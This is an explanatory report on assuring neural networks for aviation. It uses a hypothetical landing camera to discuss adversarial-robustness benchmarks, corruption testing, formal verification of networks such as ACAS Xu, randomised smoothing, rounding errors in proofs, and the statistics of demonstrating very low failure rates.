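| Early adversarial training | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable neural ODE | 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
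| Highest-ranked network | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

The most dependable defence has been adversarial training, in which developers search for adversarial inputs during training and teach the network the correct answers for them. The highest-ranked network was trained this way with 300 million synthetic images, but it still misclassifies at least one permitted altered version of more than a quarter of the test photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%.

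Standardised tests can still overestimate robustness. The network with the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, ranks second because a different attack reduced its score to 73.10%. An assessor should therefore ask who tried to break the network, how much they knew about its design and how long they spent, and should prefer a tester who gains nothing from a high score.

### Whether the standard measure suits approval

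The limit of 8/255 makes research results comparable, but it is not based on a hazard analysis. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises it as unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors identify nearly all images altered by AutoAttack. This is only partly reassuring, since an attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it too. The paper also finds that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises, so scores on very small images may be a poor guide to the robustness of a system that uses a high-resolution camera.

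The limit is usually too small to cover accidental disturbances. If vibration shifts the landing camera's image sideways by one pixel, a pixel at the edge between a white runway marking at level 220 and asphalt at level 60 can change by 160 levels. That is twenty times the limit, although a pilot would see no difference. Making the image 10% brighter changes the white marking by 22 levels. A network with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 could fail under either change. Conversely, the pattern that the search finds is so specific that sensor noise would almost never produce it.

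An average over corruptions can also hide a dangerous condition, just as the landing camera's overall failure rate hid its weakness on rainy nights. A camera that fails on 10% of images under each of noise, blur, rain and fog has the same average failure rate as one that fails on 1% under each of the first three and 37% in fog. An assessor therefore needs the result for each corruption at each strength.

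Testers also need to relate the strength of each disturbance to the operational design domain. The MLEAP Consortium describes a sensible procedure for this. Testers plot performance against disturbance strength, and where performance becomes inadequate, an expert judges whether the altered inputs are still realistic. For the landing camera, testers would have to convert "fog strength 3" to a visibility in kilometres before they could compare it with the five-kilometre minimum.

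### Whether artificial disturbances predict natural ones

Artificial corruptions are easy to produce, and developers hope that a network that copes with simulated fog will also cope with real fog. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this kind of transfer with 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Of the classifiers, 86 had some feature intended to make them robust.

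The comparison has to allow for the fact that better classifiers tend to do better everywhere. Suppose one network falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new photographs, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore used 78 ordinary classifiers to work out β, the accuracy on new data that usually accompanies a given standard accuracy, and defined:

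effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − β(accuracy on the standard test)

If ordinary networks with 80% accuracy typically fall to 68%, and those with 90% fall to 78%, then a network that falls from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of +7 points, and one that falls from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −2 points.

In many cases, robustness to artificial disturbances transferred little or not at all to natural ones. On photographs from new sources, most techniques intended to improve robustness had no benefit beyond that of higher ordinary accuracy. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but three of the best networks trained this way gained only 1.1 to 2.1 points, and another, trained on 300 million images, gained nothing.

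Adversarial training gave more favourable results on video. Taori and colleagues scored each classifier on the worst frame among the close neighbours of a chosen frame, all of which look much alike to a person. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another, so their training did carry over to small natural changes. But it also made them less accurate before any such change. Among networks of one common design, those with adversarial training were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames of the two sets than those without it. Reporting only the drop in accuracy between frames would therefore favour the network that is less accurate on the worst frames.

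*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of synthetic corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, and offers a method for choosing them. A developer of the landing camera could record a modest number of approaches in real rain and haze, test several candidate networks on them, and keep the synthetic corruptions under which the networks rank in the same order as they do in the real conditions.

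Small-change tests are still useful despite these findings. If a change that no person would notice makes a network mistake a runway for a road, the network must be relying on something other than the features that make it a runway. Even if that exact change never occurs in flight, the same dependence might cause errors when the camera or the lighting changes. RobustBench also lists research in which robustness to small changes helped with interpreting networks and with resisting other kinds of disturbance. This justifies searching for such changes to find weaknesses and compare designs, but robust accuracy cannot be used as a failure rate.

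### Consistency in general-purpose models

Another way to test robustness is to vary the task itself and check whether a model gets every version right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 18 general-purpose AI models that accept both text and images. Its 544 questions are easy for most people; one asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in each family require the same skill but differ in names, order or layout.

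Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the probability that four answers drawn from them are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that answers correctly in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83% but a consistency score of 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are right.

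The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and each solved every family at least once. On average, they got all 16 answers right in 85.8% of families, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors had been random, with 97% accuracy on every answer, that average would have been only about 61%. Errors were therefore concentrated on particular questions, and often on the same ones for different models. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three variants together accounted for 11. A tester who used only one of those three would probably have concluded that the models could do the task.

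Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. With longer reasoning, the all-correct score of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so 85.8% does not estimate how these models perform in everyday use. For comparison, a single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, though nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries. Kelly and colleagues describe their study as measuring reliability, but without an operational profile it is closer to a test of robustness and repeatability. Repeating a question matters for these models because their output is partly random. A frozen landing camera has no such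 randomness, so its testers would learn nothing from repeating a test, though they would learn a great deal from testing close variants of each approach.

### MLEAP's comparison of methods

The MLEAP study also compared three broad ways of assessing robustness and stability. Statistical methods measure performance on a chosen set of original or altered inputs. Formal methods try to prove that no disturbance within a stated range changes the output. Empirical methods, in MLEAP's sense, include field trials, expert judgement of individual outputs, and public benchmarks. Belkacem and colleagues summarise their suitability roughly as follows:

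| Property | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training process | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Robustness in rare combinations of conditions | Suitable | Possible alongside statistical methods | Possible for very specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Whether repeated decisions could lead to a forbidden state, such as a collision | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
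| Main limit on scale | Can only sample the inputs | Covers small regions around chosen inputs | Needs people |

These grades are judgements made before the experiments. The consortium left field trials and expert review out of its tests because they are hard to scale, so it has no results to support their low grades. Field trials are the only method in the table that exposes the complete system to real disturbances.

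To test the stability of training, the partners removed some of the data and trained again. For a network that recognises craters in spacecraft images, removing about 10% of some 1,000 training images made accuracy drop sharply, and removing slightly more restored it. The images whose removal caused the drop mostly showed craters from directly above, while those whose removal restored accuracy showed them at a slant. The partners inferred that the network had learned two kinds of crater and that accuracy depended on the balance between them. For a network that classifies heart rhythms, removing a single recording from each class changed test accuracy by around 10 points. Randomness in training may have caused part of these swings. The test was impractical for air traffic speech because the partners estimated that training the large model once on their server's ordinary processors would take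 2,000 days.

Statistical tests of the aircraft-damage detector were easier to run and revealed clear weaknesses. The partners blurred, brightened or added noise to 522 test photographs at increasing strengths. Detection of one class of dent deteriorated badly under every disturbance, while detection of the other class withstood slightly stronger levels of some. An assessor could not pass or fail the detector on these results because the partners did not set the strongest blur or brightness that it must tolerate in service.

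Formal methods gave mixed results. For the craters, the more precise of two techniques proved that 1,212 of 1,312 images would keep their classification if every pixel changed by up to one level, but only 157 if the change was up to two levels. The remaining images may be unstable, or the technique may be too coarse to prove that they are stable. The partners did better with a disturbance that occurs in use, the bright streaks that radiation leaves on a camera sensor. They proved stability for 50% of the images (68% in one class and 25% in the other), even when the pixels along a streak could take any value.

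On the much larger damage detector, the proof method worked only for changes of about one level near each detected mark, and larger changes gave no meaningful result. Within that range, all 105 detections in 48 photographs were stable, although 44 of them were wrong.

In the heart-rhythm trial, robustness testing had a more practical use because it helped to find faults in the data. Some of the recordings whose classification changed most easily turned out to have wrong labels. The consortium used Numalis's own proof tool in this trial and on the damage detector, so the tool's failures deserve more weight than its high grades.

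For speech, the partners shortened 3,595 recordings to imitate faster talking. Two transcription systems performed fairly well until the recordings were about 25% shorter, after which one deteriorated faster than the other. Accents were harder to test because the partners could not generate a new accent from existing recordings and would have needed recordings of other speakers. The consortium recommends combining the methods. For the landing camera, that could mean searching for harmful small changes, measuring performance at each realistic strength of rain and blur, and flying real approaches to find disturbances missing from the simulations.

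## Robustness and correctness established by proof

Unlike a search for harmful changes, formal verification can show that the landing camera's network makes no errors in a stated region of inputs, because it covers every input there, including those that nobody has tried. A developer chooses an input region X and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a proof then establishes that:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

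For example, X might contain every version of one greyscale runway photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than two levels, and Y might contain every output that places the runway's corners within three pixels of their true positions. With a million pixels and five possible values for each, X contains 5 to the power of a million images. The proof covers all of them without assuming how often each occurs, but it does not apply to images outside X.

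A verifier is a program that searches for an input x in X whose output is outside Y. It may find one, called a counterexample, prove that none exists, or give no answer because time ran out or its method was too coarse. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a proof of a false property, and *complete* if it can prove every true one, given enough time. Soundness matters more for approval, because an unsound verifier could lead an assessor to accept a dangerous network, while an incomplete one only wastes effort.

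### How verifiers reach a proof

A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 is enough to show the main methods:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose that the developers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range and works forward through the network:

1. Both inputs lie in [0, 1], so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie in [−1, 1].
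2. Replacing negative values with zero puts h₁ and h₂ in [0, 1].
3. Their sum y therefore lies in [0, 2].

The limit of 2 is correct but too high to prove the property. The output h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, but the calculation allows both outputs to be 1 at once. Its result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others.

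Splitting the problem into cases restores the lost connection:

- If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₂ is larger, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1. Each case fixes every unit as either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. This reduces the network to a linear formula, which is easy to bound. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids this kind of growth for every network. Verifiers can still avoid most of the cases in practice. For example, if interval arithmetic shows that a unit's input stays positive throughout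 the region, that unit is always on and needs no split.

A tighter over-approximation can also reduce the need for splitting. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) lies on or below the line (z + 1)/2, so h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and shows that y is at most 1, without any splitting. Bounds are rarely this tight in larger networks, because the gaps between the lines and the true outputs accumulate from layer to layer. Many verifiers therefore use branch and bound, in which they calculate linear bounds, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and calculate again.

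A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy the network's formulas, the limits on its inputs and the forbidden result (here, y above 1.5) all at once. The standard simplex method does this for linear constraints but cannot handle the "max" in each unit. Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, extends simplex by letting units break their "max" rule at first and then repairing them one at a time. It splits a unit's "max" into separate cases only after repairing that unit repeatedly (five times in their experiments). The search ends with either a counterexample or a contradiction in every case, which proves that the forbidden result cannot occur.

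### The proofs for ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, one of the MLEAP study's applications, is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its inputs are the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, the intruder's relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). Its designers worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 networks, totalling less than 3 MB, to replace the table. Each network handles one combination of previous advice and time to loss of separation, and has five inputs and 300 units in six layers.

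Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out wrong advice in the situations between them. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties and tried to prove them on up to 45 networks each:

| Property | Networks proved | Networks with a counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are best) | 41 | 0 | 4 |
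| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other specific regions | 1 for each | 0 | 0 |

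The runs that gave an answer took about ten days of computing in total. Checking property 1 took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum.

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst after the network has advised a turn, even if the intruder is far away. The requirement was wrong, which a verifier cannot detect, so somebody who understands the system has to examine the counterexamples.

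### Pairing a network with a table of its errors

Even if all ten properties held, the networks could still disagree with the original table elsewhere. In a study from August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, remove every such disagreement on a grid of situations. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, used HCAS and VCAS, which are simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. Their method has four steps:

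1. Train the networks on the whole table, because the aim is to memorise it rather than to generalise.
2. Run every grid point through the networks and compare the advice with the table.
3. Store the correct advice for every point that a network gets wrong.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point and look it up among the stored errors. Use the network only if it is not there.

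| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers × units per layer | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Average agreement with the table before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

After correction, agreement on the grid is 100% by construction. A less accurate network needs a larger table of errors, but the combined system is just as correct. The choice of architecture therefore affects only the resources the system needs, and three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best. The researchers argue that the complete check leaves no generalisation gap, which would satisfy EASA's objective LM-04 without a statistical bound. There is no gap on the grid, but separate rules may still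 cap the assurance level of a learned component.

The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs and report reductions by factors of about 860 and 18. But their networks replace the much smaller HCAS and VCAS tables, which have about 2.2 million and 36 million grid points. A plain list of the best advice, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the combined systems. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, and warn that a version for the full ACAS X would be considerably larger. The study shows how to guarantee correct advice on a grid, but it does not yet show that doing so saves memory.

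The guarantee also depends on rounding each situation to a grid point. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring points, so their advice may differ from the rounded system's. In 2021, Damour and colleagues published an earlier version that covered continuous regions instead of single grid points. They divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check that the network's advice agreed with the table's throughout each box. Where the proof failed, they stored the table's entries. This version covered only one time value and one pair of speeds, and the networks alone took up at least 122 MB.

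### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers each year in a competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits with branch and bound. These are some of its results, where "settled" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample:

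| Network | Weights and other parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 settled |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 proved |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 settled |
| Classifiers for photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 settled |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 proved |

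Verifying ACAS Xu has become much faster. Property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours per network in 2017, whereas α,β-CROWN settled many of the 2026 problems in about two seconds. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's calculation almost fixed. The transformers, a newer type of network with more complicated operations, are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but many of their properties remained unproved when every colour value could change by one level.

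Proof can also establish a minimum for robust accuracy, which testing cannot. For one network trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN proved that 35.49% of the CIFAR-10 test images keep their correct class when every colour value can change by up to 8 levels. It left only 1.34% of the images unsettled, so the true figure is at most 36.83%. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 57.19%, more than 36 percentage points below that of the highest-ranked network on RobustBench. Developers who want a proof may therefore have to accept a much less accurate network.

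Verifiers contain errors. Ladner and colleagues marked at least one answer as incorrect, or as lacking a valid counterexample, for eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one such answer. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. That benchmark leaves out most properties with known counterexamples, so it could not show whether those proofs were sound, and ACT had ten results marked wrong on other benchmarks. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no results marked wrong, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. An assessor could then trust a simple checker instead of the much more complicated verifier.

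### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee for networks of any size, because it uses only their outputs. The developers add random noise to an image many times, classify every noisy copy and take the most common answer. This vote is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If the noise is bell-shaped with spread σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer, with p above one half, that answer cannot change for any disturbance smaller than:

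R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. R is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. The formula works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so the winning share can fall only gradually, and it stays above one half as long as the shift is smaller than R.

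Developers estimate p from a sample because they cannot test every possible noisy copy. If all 1,000 copies in a sample get the same answer, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, R is then about 0.62. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, each value can change by about 2.8 levels out of 255. For a camera image with three million values, the same R allows a change of less than a tenth of a level in each.

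The 0.1% risk is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate, not the share of disturbances that are harmful. A correct certificate covers every disturbance smaller than R. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the aircraft would have to run the vote in flight. At ten images a second and 1,000 copies of each, the landing camera would need 10,000 network evaluations a second. The network must also work well on very noisy images, which usually reduces accuracy.

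Some verifiers now offer another statistical option for large networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, two of the 2026 entrants rely on conformal methods, which use sample runs to estimate a range that will contain the outputs with a stated probability.

### From one photograph to a whole encounter

Most proofs about image networks are local, meaning they cover small changes to particular photographs. The landing camera will never capture exactly those photographs again. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove a global property, that no two similar inputs anywhere produce very different outputs. This requires analysing two copies of the network side by side, and they succeeded only for small networks.

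Random sampling can extend local proofs to new images. If a verifier proves the correct result for 950 out of 1,000 randomly chosen images, the other 50 count as errors and the observed worst-case error is at most 5%. Adding Hoeffding's margin of 3.9 percentage points gives an upper bound of 8.9% on the worst-case error for new images from the same source, with 95% confidence. This bound combines a proof about disturbances with a statistical estimate about images, so it depends on how well the sample represents that source.

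Developers can also choose regions that correspond to physical changes. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. But the movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

For a controller, developers can use closed-loop analysis, which follows the network and the vehicle together over time. In collision avoidance, the analysis would start from a set of possible positions and calculate all the advice the network might give there. Equations of motion would then give every position the aircraft could reach by the next step, and the analysis would repeat from those positions. If none of these sets contains a collision, no encounter that begins in the starting set can end in one. The sets are over-approximations and may grow until they include collisions that could never happen. The result also depends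 on correct assumptions about how the aircraft, the pilot and the intruder behave.

Christensen and colleagues note that researchers have already proved closed-loop properties for HCAS and VCAS. VNN-COMP includes 12 problems in which a safety condition must hold over a vehicle's or machine's entire range of states, with its movement built into the network. The winner proved the condition in six problems and found counterexamples in the other six. However, these systems have at most six state variables, far fewer than the pixels in a camera image.

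### Requirements that nobody can write in mathematics

A proof needs a mathematical definition of acceptable output, and nobody has one for "this image contains a pedestrian". Local robustness instead uses a person's label for one photograph and requires the network to give similar photographs the same label. If that label is wrong, a proof would show that the network consistently gives the wrong label. The damage detector in the MLEAP study likewise made wrong detections that were provably stable.

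Some useful requirements need no definition of the object. Collins Aerospace proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark for networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components. It requires that a small disturbance of the sensor readings change the prediction only slightly, that certain shifts in the readings move it in the right direction, and that some ranges of readings always give a prediction within an expected range. These conditions could catch serious errors, but a network could satisfy them all and still predict badly.

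Another approach is to generate the images with a neural network. A benchmark for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway joins two networks. The first produces a camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation, and the second steers from that image. A verifier can then check a range of positions without a definition of what a taxiway looks like. The winning verifier proved 59 of the 60 properties and found a counterexample to the other. However, the proofs cover only images that the first network can produce, and a real taxiway with puddles or worn paint may look different from all of them.

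NASA researchers have also tried to extract properties from the trained network. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes a tool, Prophecy, which infers likely rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output will be that" and then tries to prove them. Such a rule describes what the network does, so an engineer still has to decide whether the network should behave that way. Brat also notes that NASA's tool for writing formal requirements would need to be extended to handle probabilistic requirements, such as a limit on how often a network may miss a pedestrian.

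### Proofs and computer arithmetic

Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a simple example. In exact arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 1. A computer using the common double-precision format with downward rounding gets 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down to 2⁵³. If the computer subtracts before adding, it gets 1. The same network can therefore give different outputs on two processors that add numbers in a different order. The paper concludes that verifying the exact network is a mistake, because that is not the network people deploy.

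These errors can invalidate real certificates. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents an efficient way to find inputs that violate a property that a complete verifier has "proved". The attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found harmful changes, smaller than the certified limit, to unaltered test images. Katz and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2017. Their program measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary, but they wrote that this did not guarantee soundness.

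One remedy is to account for rounding in the proof. Interval arithmetic can do this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the range always contains the exact result. PyRAT, the verifier that came third in VNN-COMP 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Developers can also avoid floating-point errors by using a network that calculates with whole numbers, but this requires a verifier made for such networks.

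A safety margin is simpler where the property allows it. If a proof shows that the correct class always leads by at least 0.01, and rounding can change each score by at most 0.001, the lead cannot fall below 0.008. The developers must still establish the rounding limit for the software and processor used in flight. For a finite grid such as that of HCAS, they do not need this limit if they run the complete check with the same software and type of computer as the aircraft uses, because the stored errors will then include any caused by rounding.

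## Reliability: estimating how often the system fails

Formal proofs cover stated regions of inputs, so they cannot establish how often the landing camera will fail on the images it captures in service. To estimate that rate, developers have to run the camera in realistic conditions and count its failures. The second premise of the argument for approval is that they have run it often enough to support the claim that its failures are as rare as the safety target requires.

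### The zero-failure rule

The best possible test result is no failures at all. If each use fails with probability p, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

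Three hundred failure-free uses therefore support the claim that p is below 1%. Hoeffding's limit would need about 15,000 because it has to hold for any error rate. For any target, the number of failure-free uses needed to support a claim that p is below it is three divided by the target. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, testers need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying without a break. Rushby's figure of 114,000 years corresponds to one billion hours, which would give only 63% confidence.

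The table applies the rule to the landing camera, on the assumptions that each flight lasts two hours and ends in one approach, that every camera failure causes the failure condition, and that 1,000 aircraft each make four flights a day.

| Failure condition | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Failure-free approaches needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 1,500 | 9 hours |
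| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 | 38 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 15 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 billion | 1,000 years |

Testing is practical for the two milder classes if the camera is good enough. A camera that failed at operator 1's rate of 0.79 per 100 approaches would have about one chance in 150,000 of passing even the shortest of these tests.

The rule can also reject systems that meet the target. A system that fails at exactly the target rate has only a 5% chance of passing, and a system must fail about 58 times less often than that to have a 95% chance. If a failure occurs, testers can continue as long as the developers leave the system unchanged, but the total testing required rises from 3 divided by the target rate to 4.7 divided by it, and to 6.3 divided by it after a second failure.

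### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In 1993, two papers argued that statistical methods could not remove this obstacle. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

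Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined reliability growth models. These models predict a repaired program's reliability from the times between failures as programmers find and fix successive bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

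Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failure. For an assessor with no earlier opinion, they calculated the chance of a further t hours without failure as:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about one chance in a million of running another billion. An assessor who wants an even chance of another billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion hours without failure.

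Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove rarer ones. In tests of a command and control system, the total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

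Both papers are about hand-written software, but the arithmetic does not depend on how the program was made. Development assurance, the usual substitute for a measured failure rate, cannot make a plausible case that an image network with known errors is free of faults.

Testing can support less demanding targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which no one may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is unlikely to be practical in all of them.

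### The calculation for driverless cars

Human drivers are the natural benchmark for driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this benchmark to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They put the death rate on American roads at 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

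Measuring the rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. The relative uncertainty of a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so an estimate to within 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites another RAND estimate, that demonstrating a 20% improvement on human drivers would take five billion miles. It criticises this and similar estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

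Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles. The same fleet could cover the necessary 3.9 million injury-free miles in about two months. Developers can therefore measure injury rates during a test programme, but deaths are too rare to measure with most test fleets before the cars go on sale.

### Using evidence from before the test

One response is to count other evidence as well as test miles. Bayesian inference combines an assessor's belief before the test, the prior, with the test results. But an assessor may choose a prior for mathematical convenience, and its details can then determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues,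 2011) gave an early formal treatment, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the approach to driverless cars.

Suppose that, before any road tests, an assessor is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most ε, one tenth of the human rate p. The assessor has no view about the other 10%. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε with 90% probability and only just above p with 10% probability. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is:

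0.9 × e^(−εn) / [0.9 × e^(−εn) + 0.1 × e^(−pn)]

This reaches 95% after 76 million miles instead of 275 million. Other starting points give very different results:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount. Somebody has to justify that confidence, and a developer might point to a good record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an assessor starts with no opinion and a method succeeds n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old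 ones and that somebody has confirmed that the old ones met their targets.

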